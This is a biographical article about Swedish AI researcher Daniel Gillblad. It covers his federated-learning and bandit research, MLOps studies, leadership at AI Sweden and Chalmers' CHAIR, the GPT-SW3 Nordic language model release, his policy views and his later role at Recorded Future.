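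Mixtures of experts date from 1991 and have since become common in large language models, where their main advantage is that they need less computation. Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of Mixtral 8×7B, which uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one). The 2020 federated mixture does not reduce computation in this way, because it always runs both models.

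Federated learning research has also moved on to data that change over time. *Fisher-Routed Mixture of Experts for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers clients that keep encountering new classes. For each training example, the method compares what an expert could learn with the risk that it would forget older classes. It also discourages sending most examples to a few experts. Isaksson and his co-authors addressed a similar problem with random choices.

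### Choosing partners privately

Without a server, each participant, or node, has to find partners whose data resemble its own. An earlier method had each node test other nodes' models on its own data and favour those that did well. This works, but it exposes each model to the node that tests it, and attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model.

In *Efficient Node Selection in Private Personalized Decentralized Learning* (2023), Listo Zec, Östman and colleagues used secure aggregation to show a node only the average of several models. A simple version uses random numbers that add up to zero. Suppose three partners have parameter values of 2, 4 and 9. They add 5, −3 and −2 respectively, then send the results, 7, 1 and 7. The node can calculate the average, 5, but can't tell which partner has the 9.

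The node can now judge only groups of partners. With 100 nodes and groups of three, it has 156,849 possible groups and, in the experiments, 200 rounds to try them. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best slot machine by playing. The researchers made it manageable by assuming that groups with members in common perform similarly, so that one trial is informative about 13,968 others. If a group achieves accuracy α, the node provisionally assumes that a group sharing u of its members can achieve at most

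min(α + q/u, 1)

where q is a margin that may shrink during training. Suppose a group achieves 0.60 and q is 0.20. A group that shares two members then has a limit of 0.70, and one that shares a single member has a limit of 0.80. If the best group so far averages 0.75, the node skips the former and may still try the latter.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with five clusters of nodes, the version with a shrinking margin reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the earlier method, which has no privacy protection. Nodes that trained alone reached 75.7%, those with random partners 67.8%, and those that knew their own cluster from the start 85.2%. Listo Zec and colleagues wrote in the abstract that their method surpasses earlier non-private ones, but in the conclusion that it is comparable to them. The results support the claim in the conclusion, since this version did better than the earlier method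 in three of six comparisons.

They left open how privacy depends on group size. In a group of three, a node that colludes with two partners can subtract their models from the total to obtain the third. Overlapping groups might also leak information late in training, when models change little. Comparing the average of A, B and C with that of A, B and D would then roughly reveal the difference between C and D. *P4* (2024), a paper on private peer-to-peer learning, cites the work.

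### Decisions without a central controller

Gillblad's other bandit paper, *Decentralized Online Bandit Optimization on Directed Graphs with Regret Bounds* (Östman, Gattami and Gillblad, 2023), is about how players coordinate decisions when they act in a set order, see what certain earlier players did, and all receive the same reward at the end of the round. Each player keeps a separate learning algorithm for every combination of actions it might see. If a leader has three possible actions, a follower who watches the leader runs three algorithms.

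The measure of success is regret, the difference between the reward the players collect and what the best fixed combination of actions would have earned. For a leader with A₁ actions and a follower with A₂, Östman and his co-authors proved that expected regret after T rounds is at most

4√(A₁A₂T) + 4√(A₁T) + A₁ + 1

The corresponding limit for a single controller who chooses both actions is 4√(A₁A₂T) + 1, so the other terms in the two-player limit are due to decentralisation. If each player has three actions and rewards are between 0 and 1, the two-player limit is about 1,897 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.19 per round, and about 0.02 per round after a million rounds.

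Östman and colleagues also simulated a planner who sets tax rates and three workers who then decide how much to work, with 243 possible combinations. The players eventually settled on a good joint strategy, with regret well below the theoretical limit. But the method scales badly, because a player who watches nine others with three actions each would need 19,683 learners. The researchers suggested using dependencies among players, much as the partner-selection method uses overlap between groups.

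### Machine learning in production

Gillblad co-wrote two studies from 2023 on MLOps, or machine learning operations, which covers how companies deploy, monitor and retrain models. They returned to a concern of his thesis, the work that surrounds a model in practice. His co-authors were Meenu Mary John and Helena Holmström Olsson of Malmö University and Jan Bosch of Chalmers. In *Towards MLOps*, written without Gillblad, these three had already proposed a maturity model and checked it in three companies.

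*Advancing MLOps from Ad hoc to Kaizen* (John, Gillblad and colleagues, 2023) describes five stages of MLOps adoption, based on a study of seven companies. A company starts with improvised methods, then standardises and automates its data handling. Next it standardises its model work, still done by hand, and later automates that too. In the final stage, Kaizen (Japanese for continuous improvement), it keeps refining the whole process. *Exploring Trade-Offs in MLOps Adoption* (John, Olsson and colleagues, 2023) examines the compromises companies make in business, architecture, process and organisation as they adopt MLOps. It draws on nine practitioners from seven companies, apparently the same seven as in the other study.

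*An empirical guide to MLOps adoption* (John, Olsson and Bosch, 2025), which Gillblad did not co-author, described the interviews in more detail and extended the research to fourteen companies. The original seven volunteered from among AI Sweden's 120 partners, and no company supplied more than two interviewees, so the sample may not be typical. Only one, a bank, had automated deployment, monitoring and retraining. A game company used bots to test new levels, and a vehicle manufacturer had an app that turned speech into text and tagged maintenance problems.

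Practitioners at the additional companies found the model useful but doubted that its stages follow one another so neatly. One at a vehicle manufacturer said a new data source can mean restarting the data work, so data and model practices have to mature in parallel. Another, at a telecom company, said one business can be at different stages in different areas. John and colleagues kept the five stages but added quality checks and clearer rules for retraining. They also compared the example from each of the seven original companies with the stage its circumstances called for, and found that five fell short of that stage.

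Gillblad's contribution to the 2023 studies is unclear. Contacts at AI Sweden helped find the companies, and someone there reviewed the interview questions, but the 2025 article does not name these people. Its contribution statement credits John with the investigation and analysis, and Holmström Olsson and Bosch with supervision.

Later papers discuss both the trade-offs and the practical difficulties. *MLTradeOps* (2026) proposes managing trade-offs as part of the MLOps workflow. *Industrial MLOps* (2026), a review of work in manufacturing, reports that models which do well on fixed datasets still struggle with changing data from the factory floor.

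## AI Sweden, Chalmers and Recorded Future, 2019 to 2026

Gillblad became part-time Co-Director of AI Sweden, then called AI Innovation of Sweden, on 1 September 2019. He remained head of AI research at RISE and continued to work from Stockholm. On 18 December 2020 he moved to AI Sweden full-time, and on 1 October 2021 he also became Director of CHAIR. He appears to have left both posts in the autumn of 2023, when he joined Recorded Future.

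### AI Sweden and the work with Martin Svensson

AI Sweden tries to get Swedish companies and public bodies to use AI, mostly by having its partner organisations share knowledge, tools and costs. The innovation agency Vinnova, regions, municipalities and the partners fund it, according to its 2024 policy proposal, *An AI Strategy for Sweden*. Lindholmen Science Park in Gothenburg hosts it. AI Sweden had close to 100 partners when Gillblad joined full-time. By January 2026, it had more than 170 partners and over 100 people (AI Sweden, 2026).

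The partners also control AI Sweden. Under the rules in its *Governance*, each partner sends one representative to a yearly forum, which appoints a steering committee of six to ten members. The committee approves the budget, the main strategic goals and any new partners. The committee elected in June 2023 had a chairman from AstraZeneca and members from Volvo Cars, H&M and the Swedish Forest Agency, among others. Gillblad and his Co-Director, Martin Svensson, attended as appointees. They could therefore propose a direction for AI Sweden but needed the committee's approval.

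AI Sweden's *AI Innovation of Sweden strengthens the management team with Daniel Gillblad* (2019) describes Svensson as responsible for operations and Gillblad for "scientific vision". When Gillblad went full-time, AI Sweden described his area as research and strategy. He said he made the move because Sweden had to adopt AI faster to benefit from it in competitiveness and public services, and because he could contribute most by committing to this fully.

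It is unclear how strictly the two men kept to this division. Svensson signed the 2024 strategy proposal as Managing Director, so the shared leadership apparently ended when Gillblad left. Annika Elfström took over from Svensson as acting director in January 2026.

### Director of CHAIR

Chalmers set up CHAIR in January 2019. The Chalmers Foundation, its main funder, committed 317 million kronor for 2019 to 2028, according to *A new Chalmers centre for artificial intelligence*, a blog post by one of the researchers who planned the centre. He expected that contributions from industry might double the total.

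CHAIR supports basic and applied AI research, coordinates AI work across the university's departments and contributes to teaching. Chalmers' *About CHAIR* divides the research into three tracks: the foundations of AI, AI as a tool for science, and applications. Within these tracks, researchers propose and run temporary programmes called themes. In September 2023 the themes included interpretable AI (models whose reasoning people can follow) and robotics for health and rehabilitation. Chalmers' *CHAIR Core partners* lists Ericsson, Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Volvo Cars, Volvo Group and Zeekr Tech EU as strategic partners.

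Gillblad was given both jobs partly because of those partners. AI Sweden noted in *Daniel Gillblad will help bridge the gap between AI application and research* (2021) that CHAIR's closest partners also belonged to AI Sweden. A company such as Volvo Cars could then, at least in principle, take up a research question at Chalmers and test the answer with other users through AI Sweden.

How much time he gave to each post is not public. A Chalmers job advertisement, *Professor Of Ai/machine Learning And Scientific Leader Of Chair Centre* (2024), offers a rough guide, as it reserved a quarter of a full-time job for leading the centre's research. The advertised job title differs from Gillblad's, so the duties may have differed too. The new leader was to shape how CHAIR would work for the coming decade. Chalmers later recruited Alexandre Proutiere, a KTH professor, as the centre's part-time scientific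 advisor.

### GPT-SW3

AI Sweden's best-known project in these years was GPT-SW3, a large language model for Swedish and its neighbouring languages. Such a model learns to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. After the Swedish words for "Stockholm is Sweden's", it should give a high probability to the word for "capital". AI Sweden built GPT-SW3 with RISE and the media and language group of WASP, a large Swedish research programme in AI and autonomous systems.

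The preprint *GPT-SW3* (2023) describes models with 126 million to 40 billion parameters. The training data came to about 320 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and program code. No large ready-made collection of Nordic text existed, so the developers compiled their own, and they considered finding enough good text perhaps the hardest part of the work. The largest model had about eight training tokens per parameter. A common rule of thumb at the time was about twenty, or 800 billion tokens for a model of that size.

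Gillblad probably did little of the technical work. *GPT-SW3*, the published paper by Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, has nine authors, and he is not one of them. The last author is Magnus Sahlgren, with whom Gillblad had written about learning machines at RISE. His visible role was explaining the project to the public. He was interviewed about the launch on *Nyhetsmorgon*, a morning programme on the Swedish channel TV4, and wrote the post that announced the first release.

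In the post *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, Gillblad (2023) named three difficulties with sharing the models. People could use them to produce hateful or misleading text. The models might also reproduce biases and sensitive information from the training data, and they needed more computing power than many potential users had. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

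Gillblad argued that the only way to get value from the models and learn how to reduce their problems was to try them on real tasks and share what people learned. AI Sweden therefore began with a restricted release in January 2023. Applicants had to accept a licence and promise to report their findings and not use the models in harmful ways. WASP (2023) noted that each application would be reviewed by hand.

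The argument works better for flaws in the model than for deliberate misuse. If a model handles a dialect badly or repeats a prejudice, users with real tasks are likely to notice, and their reports can help the developers improve it. Someone who plans to produce propaganda, however, can make the promise and break it. Manual review may stop some of these applicants, but the developer cannot take a model back once someone has downloaded it.

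The restricted phase lasted almost ten months, and Gillblad had probably left AI Sweden before it ended. On 16 November 2023, AI Sweden released the models openly and declared the development phase over. Anyone could now build on them, although AI Sweden warned that GPT-SW3 was not a product and came without support.

### "AI, Sweden and the world"

Gillblad gave his fullest account of AI policy in a March 2023 essay, *AI, Sweden and the world* (Gillblad, 2023). He argued that because few people still doubted the importance of AI, national efforts should focus less on raising awareness and more on putting systems into responsible use. He thought many organisations had moved beyond trial projects and now needed help with products and services that had to work every day. His two 2023 studies of machine learning in production covered a similar subject.

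He also said that private companies, mostly American, were developing large models, and that Sweden had no comparable companies. He still considered it important for Sweden and Europe to take part, partly so that the models would represent their languages and people. Since Sweden could not copy the American approach, he said, it would have to rely on collaboration, and he offered GPT-SW3 as evidence that this was possible.

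GPT-SW3 partly supports that claim. Public bodies and researchers in a small country trained a model with 40 billion parameters and gave it away, but that doesn't show they could keep up with companies that release a new model every few months. Keeping up would take steady funding, and Gillblad called for "concerted efforts" without estimating their cost or proposing who should pay.

The essay's most concrete proposal was a national infrastructure for what he called AI artifacts, meaning everything that developers reuse: datasets, trained models, benchmarks, code and descriptions of all of these. For example, a hospital that wants a program to summarise patient notes could adapt an existing Swedish language model with its own notes, test it on a benchmark that other hospitals also use, and run it on shared computers. Without such resources, each hospital would have to find or build every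 part itself. Gillblad stressed that the parts depend on one another, since a model is of little use without a computer that can run it or a description of the data it was trained on.

He also wanted universities and companies to share people as well as results. Researchers were publishing more papers than ever, he wrote, but much of that work had yet to benefit industry or society, and universities had little part in building the largest models. He saw a possible alternative in loose groups of researchers that had produced open models very quickly, and suggested that Sweden try similar collaborations with goals other than publication.

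Gillblad also wrote in the essay that he suspected the searches for new materials, proteins and code have much in common. Each can mean looking through an enormous set of possibilities for a good one. If the searches are similar, a method that works in one field might work in another, and Sweden could build on research areas where it is already strong. His 2005 work on industrial simulators was a small example of such a search.

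### The Luleå panel and the question of risk

In May 2023 Gillblad took part in a panel at the ministerial meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, northern Sweden. The council was a forum in which European and American officials coordinated policy. His fellow panellists came from the AI companies Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, and two organisations that work on the social effects of technology. Officials at the event included US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission.

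Gillblad argued there that "we will all benefit from sharing data, models, and benchmarks", as AI Sweden (2023) quoted him. He presented this openness as a complement to joint regulation. Benchmarks are probably the easiest of the three to share. If an American company reports that its model answers 85% of one set of questions correctly, and a European agency measures 78% on another set, nobody can tell whether the two results conflict. A common test would make the results comparable, although a public test becomes less reliable once its questions appear in training data.

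Sharing models and data is harder. Gillblad had warned in January that language models may contain sensitive information, and much of his research at the time was about letting organisations learn together without exposing their data. This may be why he asked in Luleå for "reasonable transparency" rather than complete openness. In the statement AI Sweden published, he did not say how much transparency would be reasonable or who should decide.

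Neither of Gillblad's 2023 posts discusses whether people might lose control of advanced AI systems or use them to cause mass casualties. The dangers he named were offensive or misleading text, bias, leaks of sensitive information and unequal access to computing power. His essay uses "responsible" to describe how organisations should put AI into use, but does not define it further. This does not show that he dismissed larger risks, since both texts were short and promoted AI Sweden's work.

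### Advisory roles and the 2024 strategy

Several of Gillblad's other roles are known only from short biographies. Karlstad University's biography describes him as an appointed expert in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body in which governments and experts worked on AI policy, and as a member of the Swedish government's collaboration programme on digitalisation, but gives no dates for either role. One of GPAI's expert working groups recommended that members invest in institutions for sharing data, which would have suited Gillblad's interests, but it is unclear which group he belonged to.

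In 2023 Gillblad joined a panel on European AI at the DLD AI Summit with Pegah Maham of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, according to DLD's speaker profile.

The company directory The Org, in *Daniel G*, also lists Gillblad as Associate Director of Digital Futures, a research centre in Stockholm, and as co-founder of a company named Arkus AI. Neither position has been confirmed. Arkus AI describes itself as a Stockholm start-up that develops AI for precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, but the description does not name Gillblad. The Karlstad biography says he helped set up several AI start-ups but does not name them.

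It is also uncertain whether Gillblad contributed to AI Sweden's proposal for a national strategy. Svensson and Mikael Ljungblom, the organisation's head of public policy, led the writing, and he is not among the nine people they name as giving feedback. But they credit the "leadership team" as a whole, and the work may have started while he was still part of it. One link in the references has an expiry date of 24 August 2023, so somebody was probably collecting material by then.

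The proposal resembles his essay in places. Svensson and his colleagues wanted Sweden to concentrate on using AI, and to invest jointly in computing infrastructure, large models and methods that protect privacy. They were more direct about money, and pointed out that the government had made no new dedicated investment in AI for six years. Sweden ranked 17th of 62 countries in the media company Tortoise's Global AI Index, but only 44th for government strategy. Gillblad's plan for a national infrastructure would have needed the kind of public commitment that Sweden lacked.

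### The move to Recorded Future

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking computer systems, how they do it and which weaknesses they use. Christopher Ahlberg and Staffan Truvé were among its founders in 2009, and The Org's *Recorded Future* lists its bases as Somerville, Massachusetts, and Gothenburg. In 2024 the company worked with 40 governments and many large businesses, according to Sifted. Mastercard bought it that year for $2.65 billion, and Colin Mahony became chief executive in September 2025, as Computer Weekly (2025) reported.

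The Org dates Gillblad's appointment as Chief of AI to October 2023. No company announcement confirms the month, but other evidence fits. On 21 September he was still at Chalmers, where he opened and helped to close a meeting of CHAIR's researchers, according to the agenda in *CHAIR faculty meeting* (2023). Apparently on 21 November, he appeared with Truvé in *Hot och möjligheter med AI*, Recorded Future's Swedish webinar on the threats and opportunities of AI. The Org still lists AI Sweden among his current positions, but this is probably out of date, because Recorded Future referred to his posts at AI Sweden and CHAIR as past ones in an undated webinar, *CISO Office Hour*.

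Truvé, the company's chief technology officer, had been chief executive of SICS, where Gillblad worked for 18 years. He also has a doctorate from Chalmers and later joined its university board. It is not known whether he recruited Gillblad.

Recorded Future has published little about Gillblad's duties. Its short biography of him says only that he looked forward to helping build the next generation of "AI Enabled Intelligence and Automation". The *CISO Office Hour* webinar gives some idea of his field. He and Truvé were to discuss how attackers and defenders use generative AI, how to build AI systems that withstand attack, and how far a company can automate threat detection and response.

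In this line of work, AI mostly helps analysts handle too much information. Suppose a company's records show that one of its computers contacted an unfamiliar server. A program can add what others know about the server, for example that a criminal group used it last week. It can then connect the event to two odd logins on the same day and move the case ahead of hundreds of less urgent ones.

Errors are a serious problem because real attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 alerts in a day are real, and a program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine real attacks and about 100 harmless alerts, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Gillblad had met a similar problem with fraud detection in his thesis.

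Recorded Future launched its first generative AI product on 11 April 2023 (Recorded Future, 2023), while Gillblad was still at AI Sweden and Chalmers, and he did not create it. The company had trained an OpenAI GPT model on ten years of its analysts' work to give customers automatic assessments of the threats they faced. It has since released an expanded version. In October 2025 it added Autonomous Threat Operations, which is meant to replace occasional manual searches for threats with continuous automated ones (SiliconANGLE, *Recorded Future debuts Autonomous Threat Operations to enable AI-powered continuous defense*, 2025). Gillblad had been at the company for two years by then, and the work matches his job title, but no public source describes his part in it.

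Such tools are now common. In a Recorded Future survey of 768 security professionals, 98% used AI for threat intelligence and 79% used it to enrich, connect or prioritise information (Shilovsky, 2026, *AI embedded in cyber threat intelligence, survey finds*). Many also worried about accuracy and whether they could check how a system reached its results. The 98% is probably too high, because Recorded Future sells these tools and its respondents may have been more interested in AI than most security professionals.

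Gillblad does not seem to have published any policy essays since he joined the company. Its chief strategy officer, Marie Brattberg, told Sifted in 2024 that defenders had to adopt AI quickly because their opponents were, and that pausing development would give them a lead. It is not known whether Gillblad agrees.

The Official Board still listed him as Chief of Artificial Intelligence in April 2026. It says he joined Mastercard in 2023, a year before Mastercard bought Recorded Future, presumably because it lists him under the current owner. There is no sign that he has left, but no source dated after April confirms that he still held the post in December 2026.
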